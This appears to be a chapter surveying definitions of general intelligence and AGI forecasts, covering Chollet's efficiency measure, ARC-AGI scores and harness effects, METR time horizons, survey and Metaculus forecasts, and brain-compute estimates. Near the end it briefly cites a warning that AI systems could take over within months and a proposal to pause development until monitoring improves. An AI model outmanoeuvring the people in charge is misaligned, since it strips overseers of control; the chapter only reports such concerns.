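In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, based his definition of intelligence on where a system's ability comes from. He argued that skill at a task is not intelligence, because engineers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played the equivalent of 45,000 years of games and beat the world champions, yet within days of its public release some human teams had found ways to beat it repeatedly.

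For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. His full formula is long, but a simplified version is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{S \times G}{P + E}$$

S is the skill the system reaches. G is the difficulty of generalising, which is high when the task differs greatly from anything the system has encountered. P is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and E is the relevant information it gained while learning.

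Two people might learn an unfamiliar card game until they play equally well, so that S is 1 and G is 100 for both. Each starts with 10 units of useful prior knowledge (P). The first needs 10 units of experience (E) and scores 100/20, or 5. The second needs 990 units and scores 100/1,000, or 0.1. They would do equally well on a performance test, but by Chollet's definition the first is 50 times as intelligent as the second at this task. A program whose author wrote in most of the strategy, with a P of 990 and an E of 10, also scores 0.1.

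The formula is hard to apply to an LLM, which has read far more text than any child hears. Nobody can say how much of that text is relevant to a given task, and Chollet's precise definitions of P and E can't be computed because they use Kolmogorov complexity. People present a similar problem, since a baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Chollet's practical solution was to design tasks that need only "core knowledge", the basic ideas that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist, that some things act towards goals, and that small collections can be counted. Extra knowledge should then give a machine little advantage.

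### From puzzles to games without rules

Chollet's paper came with a set of such tasks, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from task to task, so remembering old answers helps little. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

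LLMs did poorly for years on the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet's announcement, which Willison (2024) reproduces. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but Chollet still thought the model could adapt to new tasks in a way no GPT model had before.

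ARC-AGI-2 had harder puzzles of the same type. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) established in a study of human solvers that people without any training could solve every task. The winning program in the 2025 contest scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% target. Contestants had to run their programs without internet access, so they could not use the large commercial models. Those models had already scored slightly higher, and ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

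ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. At each step the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no explanation of what the shapes represent, what the actions do, or how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games require: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it.

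The score also measures efficiency. It compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from first-time human players, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level with no more actions than the baseline. The baseline is demanding, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48%.

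At the launch, the best frontier model scored 0.51% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.78% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules.

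### Does the harness count?

Both of Astra's scores come from the same network with the same weights. They differ because the software around the network let it remember different things.

OpenAI had looked into this in July, puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored so badly on simple games after solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Its staff found that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them off, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much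 text.

ARC Prize tested Astra with a standard harness and with a "provider adapter". The harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects, while the adapter preserves the model's reasoning state between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize has since tested other models with both.

| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
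| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize does not name the harness behind Fable's 97.7% on its results page, but the figure is too high to have come from the standard one. The choice of harness affects the ranking as well as the scores, with GPT-6.2 Astra first when models can keep their reasoning and Fable 5.2 first when they can't.

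Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, argues against the higher figure. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning and the standard harness. She also criticises news reports, including one by her own outlet, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses.

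She is right about the comparison, but her headline overstates it. With the standard harness, the best score by an OpenAI model rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, so the model itself must have improved a great deal. GPT-5.6 also had a harness that preserved its reasoning, yet it scored only 38.3%, on public games that seem to have been easier for it than the hidden ones. Astra needed both a better network and a working memory to reach 99.9%.

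Whether to count the harness depends on whether the test measures the bare network or the whole system, as with the memory workarounds that Hendrycks and colleagues criticise. The claim that a machine can match human intelligence concerns the whole system, and few people would judge a chess player's intelligence by making her forget her plan after every move. According to The Decoder, Chollet himself accepts that developers may use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

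Some harnesses do more than store information. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, which has a model write the rules of a game as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games without any change to their weights. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several other harnesses with similar scores, one of which cost only $400 to run. These results are weaker evidence than Astra's because developers could study the public games while designing their software. Schema also used a second model to replay the games on which the first had done badly, and kept the better score.

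Chollet's formula suggests that any knowledge of the task in a harness belongs in P, along with the rest of the system's preparation. A program that only saves the model's reasoning contains almost no information about the games. An instruction to write and test a simulation of the rules supplies part of the strategy, and building a model of the game is one of the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test. Schema's method would be useful for many other problems, though, so it is much closer to a scientific education than to a list of answers.

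### General learning or skill at ARC games

The semi-private games give some protection against memorisation, since Astra could not have looked up their rules. It had to discover them through play, which is learning by any ordinary standard, and it needed fewer actions than most people.

A smaller system shows how such learning can happen even though a network's weights normally stay fixed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on an open Chinese model that ran on a single graphics card. The agent tests a guess about the rules with a short burst of actions, then records in its own files which rules it has confirmed or ruled out, along with any scripts worth reusing. Frieder trained none of the weights on the test games, and the system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. He attributes this score to many separate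 design and training choices rather than to one decisive component. Faisal reports that the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56% and that the contest's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

The score measures only part of what Chollet meant by efficiency. ARC Prize counts the actions an agent takes inside a game, but not the text, code and practice problems used to train the model beforehand. A person who played the games equally well would have needed far less preparation. Even a model with a perfect score therefore does not meet Joscha Bach's demand for a system that learns from less than the entire internet.

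Other systems have done moderately well on the ARC puzzles with very little preparation. CompressARC, which learns from a single puzzle at a time and has no other training, solved roughly 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small network he trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules that fit the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each.

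These small programs learn efficiently, but none of them can hold a conversation or play an ARC-AGI-3 game, so being good at ARC puzzles does not require general intelligence. Chollet's definition allows for this because it measures efficiency over a stated range of tasks, and the range here is tiny. Frontier models do not have this limitation, since those that do best at the games also write software and prove theorems. The evidence for their generality comes from the full range of things they can do, and ARC-AGI-3 adds quick learning in an unfamiliar setting to that range.

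Low scores were also poor evidence against the models. GPT-5.6 had solved a famous mathematical problem while it was failing at games that people find easy. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that the low scores were a temporary effect of poor memory. Within two months this proved largely correct, although the models had also improved.

Developers may also have prepared their models for this kind of test. They can build thousands of practice games in the same style, and a model trained on these would start with a larger P, even if every hidden game was new to it. It took about five years for a model to do well on ARC-AGI-1, but less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. Either faster general progress or more deliberate preparation could explain the difference, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

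ARC Prize does not claim that Astra's result amounts to AGI. It describes its tests as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so a perfect score means that this test no longer shows a gap. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

### Is any intelligence general?

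Yann LeCun said in a podcast interview in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He thinks we seem general to ourselves because we cannot conceive of most of the problems we are unable to solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats all others on average across all possible problems, so any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that the brain's design could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people whose ancestors evolved to hunt and gather had invented chess and built airliners.

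LeCun answered that a person with endless pens and paper could indeed carry out any computation, but would be hopelessly inefficient at most of them. He offered a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the number of possible ways to sort the incoming signals into two classes is

$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

A brain has about 100 trillion connections. If 32 bits describe each connection, a brain can be in at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10^15 different states, so it can carry out only a vanishingly small fraction of those classifications.

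The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to any machine that could fit in the universe. If this makes the brain specialised, nothing could be general, and the term would no longer distinguish a person from a pocket calculator. Almost all of the classifications LeCun counts are also patternless, so each could be learned only by memorising it case by case. Legg and Hutter's measure would give each of them almost no weight, and most people would agree that failing to learn random noise is not a defect of intelligence.

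LeCun said that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He does not doubt that machines can equal people, and his view arguably implies that this is easier. If human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities, a machine can match it by reproducing those abilities, without a further ability to solve problems in general.

The philosopher Tim Crane goes further and denies that there is a single quantity to measure. Interviewed by Arnold (2026) in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he argues that "intelligent" is an evaluative word like "moral" or "rational". We use it to judge how well somebody thinks or acts, and what counts as doing well depends on the context. A person may be poor at logic but very good at understanding other people, and we call that intelligence too. Crane concludes that intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover and build into a computer.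 He also rejects the idea of a single scale running from a bacterium up to a brilliant philosopher, and with it the idea of superintelligence.

Leike and Hutter's result supports part of this. Legg and Hutter produced a single number for every agent, but the agents' ranking depends on how much weight each environment gets, and mathematics does not determine the weights. Crane would say IQ tests involve a similar choice, since he regards their narrow range of tasks as a stipulation about what to call intelligence. Because people's mental abilities tend to be correlated, a single score summarises something real about people, but it would summarise much less about machines.

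His conclusion about superintelligence does not follow. We can say that one chess player is better than another without a single scale of intelligence, and Crane accepts that scientists can study human cognitive capacities one at a time. A machine that far exceeded the best people at virtually every mental task would be superintelligent in the usual sense, however the tasks were weighted. The weights matter when a machine is ahead on some tasks and behind on others, as AI systems still were in late 2026. They could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's tests.

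## How the choice of definition moves forecasts

Any forecast of human-level AI needs a threshold. AI systems are already ahead of people at some mental tasks and behind at others, so two forecasters who agree on what machines will be able to do each year could still give dates decades apart if they use different thresholds. A small change of wording can produce such a gap, as it did in the largest survey of AI researchers up to its time.

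### A survey with two answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Most respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller random group estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would reach the task milestone by 2047 and the occupation milestone by 2116.

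This is odd, because a job consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. Both questions also concerned what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and excluded work such as jury service, for which being human is an advantage in itself.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the 69-year gap, but suggest several possibilities. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through real jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption, or pictured physical work only if the question mentioned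 occupations.

The explanation about physical work looks weak given the jobs people named. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science, healthcare, management and the arts, none of which is a manual trade.

The way Grace and colleagues combined the answers probably widened the gap. They fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. If 40% of respondents think an event almost impossible this century, the average can't reach 50% until a year by which the other 60% give the event about an 83% chance of having happened. A large sceptical minority can therefore delay the combined date by decades. The dates for a 10% chance, which depend mostly on the optimists, were only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037.

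Earlier surveys also found this gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 put a 50% chance of full automation 122 years away, much later than their date for machines that could do every task. In the 2022 survey, the 50% dates were 2060 for the tasks question and 2164 for full automation. Forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. In 2023, people who named a year for a given probability put the 50% date for the tasks question 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

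However, a much easier threshold made little difference. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked researchers when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Their 50% date was 2060, almost the same as the dates that the 2016 and 2022 surveys found for machines that could do *every* task. Many respondents may have answered from a general impression of how far off human-level AI was, with little attention to the exact criteria.

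These forecasts are now out of date. The 2023 respondents thought AI would need 17 years to be able to wire a new house and 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. As Williams reported, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, about three years after the survey. If a definition requires AI to do every task, the forecast depends on whichever task takes longest, and the respondents were badly wrong about which tasks those would be.

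In a newer panel, published in November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to compare descriptions of the world in 2030 rather than use a single threshold. On average, they gave a 23% chance to the fastest scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. This forecast is easier to interpret than a date for AGI, but the scenario still combines several abilities that may arrive at different times.

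### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus tries to avoid vagueness by writing down in advance what would settle each question. It has a weaker and a stronger question about general AI, and both require a single system to pass four tests.

| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test of the type set for the Loebner Prize's silver award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
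| Knowledge and reasoning | At least 90% on Winograd schemas (working out what a pronoun refers to) | At least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a broad set of exam questions |
| Technical skill | Beat 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people |

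The biggest difference between the questions is that the stronger one requires a system to assemble a model car. A system confined to text could prove theorems but couldn't build the car, so the stronger question is partly a forecast about robotics. Meeting its requirements would still be far easier than automating every occupation, including plumbing and nursing, because it involves only one assembly task.

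Precise criteria can also exclude systems for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. The weaker question allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data. This is a sensible precaution against memorisation, but training data drawn from much of the internet probably contains more than that, so a model trained on it could fail to qualify however good it is at mathematics.

Forecasts have changed substantially while the criteria stayed the same. According to a review by Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the median forecast on the stronger question was about 50 years away in 2020, but by December 2024 it was 2031. Forecasters had learned something about the speed of progress, so definitions explain much of the disagreement about dates, but not all of it.

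### Forecasts based on the brain

Some forecasters tried to avoid listing tasks by estimating how much computing the brain does and asking when machines would do as much.

In a 1998 essay, the roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He reckoned that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second.

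Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy compared several methods of estimating how much computing power is needed to match the brain. One starts with the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. If each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, and reproducing the effect of a signal takes between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and he thought it unlikely that more than 10^21 would be needed.

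Computer speed alone was a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. The supercomputer Roadrunner passed 10^15 operations a second in 2008, but nobody knew how to make it hold a conversation. Also in 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the same foundation, focused on the computing needed to *train* a system. She was forecasting yet another threshold, transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

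One of her estimates treats a person's upbringing as the training run. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so

$$10^{15} \text{ operations per second} \times 10^{9} \text{ seconds} = 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

Another counts the work of evolution. Cotra assumed about 10^21 animals alive at any time, most of them no more complex than tiny worms, with nervous systems doing about 10^4 operations a second. Over roughly a billion years, or more than 10^16 seconds, this gives

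$$10^{21} \times 10^{4} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41} \text{ operations}$$

For comparison, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A commenter there points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more, since the figure covers only "most" of the models.

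A model trained with 10^26 operations has used about 100 times the computation of a human upbringing, but only a quadrillionth (10^-15) of evolution's. Developers passed the upbringing estimate by about 2022, but they would need another 25 years to reach the evolution estimate, even if the computation used in training runs grew fourfold every year.

The upbringing estimate assumes that a machine can start from something as useful as a newborn's brain. Evolution has already shaped that brain, and the 10^24 figure leaves out the computation this took. The evolution estimate assumes that engineers have to repeat the entire search and can't design a better starting point or a faster method of learning. Neither assumption describes an LLM very well, since engineers designed its network and its training text already contains much of what people have worked out.

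Both estimates also assume that only function matters. Carlsmith's calculation replaces each signal at a synapse with a few arithmetic operations and leaves out the rest of the cell's chemistry. If intelligence required more of that detail, the figure could rise to his upper value of 10^21 operations a second. An upbringing would then take 10^30 operations, about 10,000 times as many as training a typical Claude model. Simulating a particular brain might take even more.

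Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, objected in 2021 that AI systems would use computing so differently from brains that the amount a brain uses is almost no guide to the amount AI needs. Results from the models of 2026 partly support his objection. With about 100 upbringings' worth of computing, they surpass almost everyone at mathematics but still fall short of people at some kinds of judgement. Kaplan also attributes most of the recent growth in abilities to better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same number of operations. The brain estimates were still useful in one respect, because they suggested in 2020 that the necessary computing might be affordable within decades, at a time when many researchers expected human-level AI much later.

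### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures the work an AI can complete and says nothing about brains. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI then tries each task several times. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

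$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon does not measure how long an AI can run unattended, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

An AI with a two-hour horizon can have much better than even odds on some two-hour tasks and much worse on others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

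In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace holds, the number of months until the horizon reaches H hours is

$$3.6 \times \log_2\left(\frac{H}{27}\right)$$

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the current horizon. Reaching it would take 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months. A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times the current horizon, and reaching it would take 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months.

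These dates depend on the choice of starting point, doubling time, success rate and kind of task. In the table, the first three change one at a time.

| Assumption | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | September 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| True horizon 2.3 times longer | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| True horizon 2.3 times shorter | January 2028 | February 2029 |
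| Doubling every 7 months | June 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 80% success, from GPT-6 Astra's reported 70 minutes in September | November 2028 | December 2029 |

The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in the human times. METR had averaged the times of successful human attempts and disregarded the failures. If all those times were wrong by as much as individual people typically differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the trend.

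METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months for the whole period since 2019, and the pace has been faster since 2024. That faster estimate also depends on the tasks used. In January, METR (2026) reported that revising the set of tasks had cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* considered a scenario in which the trend slowed to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026, but METR's November estimate shows no sign of this slowdown.

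It is also unclear whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans two minutes were almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of the human time, which gives some support to extending the trend. But very few of the tasks were close to a month long.

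An earlier forecast shows that this kind of extrapolation can work well but is hard to check. In January 2026, Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her January prediction, but it is based on new, harder tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

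### From clean tasks to real jobs

If the trend continues and an AI completes half of METR's month-long tasks in September 2027, that system would be remarkable, but it might still be unable to do an ordinary month's work.

METR's human testers start each project knowing little about it, like a new employee or outside contractor. Someone who has worked on a program for years may finish in an afternoon what takes a newcomer a week. The tasks also have clear instructions and usually an automatic test of success, while most jobs involve other people and changing goals. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several powers of ten.

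Reinforcement learning helps explain the variation. It has brought large gains in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer, but it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. If developers can't find a good training signal for such work, the horizon on software tasks could keep doubling while the horizon on research management grows slowly.

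In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap between tests and real work is already huge. He compares benchmark-based estimates of AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it completes with 80% success, with estimates based on OpenAI and Google data about how their staff use AI. For the same models, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. For the best models of early September, he estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmarks but only about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data.

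Naam gets his larger figure by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, into time horizons. METR did not measure it directly, and the conversion adds another source of error. He also acknowledges objections that some of the real tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies. Even a tenfold gap would equal 3.3 doublings, or a year at the current pace. A constant gap would delay month-long real work but not prevent it. Naam's evidence that the gap grew between June and October is more worrying for forecasters, because a growing gap would mean that real work is on a slower trend.

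### The AI Futures Project's three thresholds

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, defines thresholds by what AI can do for the companies that build it. An Automated Coder is good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough that the company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, which the group takes to mean that it can automate all white-collar work.

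AI Futures Project first used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, which required guessing how long a horizon such a system would need. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the forecasters reduced the required horizon from three years to one. At the current growth rate of METR's horizons, that reduction alone brings the forecast forward by almost six months. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, and they preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

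Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecasts sharply in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the group calculates that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%.

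All the forecasters now expect SAR to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Their methods give somewhat different dates for SAR. Extrapolating how much AI speeds up employees' work gives mid-2028, extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates gives late 2027, and the group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

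Most of the methods give similar dates, but several rely on the same evidence, much of it from one company. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and its published report had many redactions. The SAR forecast also concerns only one profession, AI research, which takes place largely on computers and whose experiments often give measurable results. An AI could meet the standard for SAR while still being poor at running a shop or comforting a patient. The authors expect SAR to speed up the development of more general systems, and their early dates for TED-AI depend on that speedup.

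Even TED-AI would not satisfy the survey's occupations question, because it covers only white-collar work, which excludes bricklaying and surgery. A forecaster could expect TED-AI in 2028 and full automation of labour decades later without contradiction. The gap between the two dates should depend on how quickly TED-AI could design capable robots and how quickly factories could build them.

Companies could also choose to slow the trend. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on AI development, based partly on how well their models predict text after pretraining. They would commit not to cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan supports shared measures for this purpose but thinks prediction error has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it leaves out everything a model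 gains from reinforcement learning.

Public debate combines several of these forecasts as though they were about the same event. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's report on Anthropic and includes a section on the question "Time Until What?" The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, warns that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. A takeover requires AI that can outmanoeuvre the people in charge, while superintelligence requires AI that is better than humans at virtually every mental task, so Patel and Christiano may disagree less than their dates suggest.

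### Claims that AGI has already arrived

Some people have stopped forecasting AGI because they think it is here. Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia also said AGI had arrived. Both had a commercial interest in saying so, since OpenAI was selling the model and Nvidia supplied much of the industry's computing hardware. Days before the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had dismissed "AGI" as a term.

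Brockman and Altman may not have disagreed about Astra. An executive can reasonably stop using a word if it can apply to an existing model or to one decades away, depending on who uses it. But dropping the word makes OpenAI harder to hold to account. Its charter promises particular conduct as AGI approaches, including helping a rival project that gets close to building safe AGI first. If the company's leaders treat AGI as a spirit or an era, outsiders can't tell when such a promise applies.

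An announcement of AGI also gives less practical information than an announcement that any of the narrower thresholds has been met. An employer deciding whether to hire an accountant would learn more from Astra's success rate on accounts, and a government worried about automated AI research would learn more from the number of human researchers OpenAI still needed. Two months after Brockman's remark, the AI Futures Project still forecast that SAR would arrive in 2027. Brockman and the project could both be right, because some definitions of AGI don't require it to be able to replace the people who build it.

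## Copying what a brain does and copying how it does it

Most of the definitions so far concern what a system can do or learn. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which means thinking by comparable processes. A system could reach the human level by methods quite unlike ours, or use processes like ours and still fall well short of that level.

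Engineers face a similar choice between functional and mechanistic replication. A functional replica does what a brain does, by any internal means. A mechanistic replica also does it the way a brain does, down to some stated level of detail. These are the ends of a range, because a copy can match a brain more or less closely. Suppose someone is working out 17 × 24 in her head.

| What the copy shares with the brain | What this means for 17 × 24 |
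|---|---|
| Outputs | It answers 408, by any method |
| Algorithm | It also takes the same steps, such as 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 |
| Circuits | It also carries out those steps with a network wired like hers |
| Biophysics | It also reproduces the voltages and chemical signals inside her cells |

In Marr's terms, the last two rows divide the hardware level in two.

No copy can match a brain in every respect. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) repeat Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's 1945 joke that a perfect model of a cat would be a second cat, or better still the original. Anyone who builds a model therefore has to choose which details to keep based on its purpose. A psychologist who wants to explain how people multiply needs a model that takes the same steps they do, but an engineer who only wants the answer can use any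 method that produces it.

Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models*, turn this range into a number. They start from psychological theories of how people understand analogies and metaphors, and list the mechanisms that the theories propose. One is that people match each item in the first situation with at most one item in the second. A model gets a score s of 1 for each mechanism it implements and 0 for each it lacks, even if its answers are right. Each mechanism has a weight w, and the weights add up to 1:

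$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \text{functional/structural ratio} = \frac{1 - S}{S + 0.01}$$

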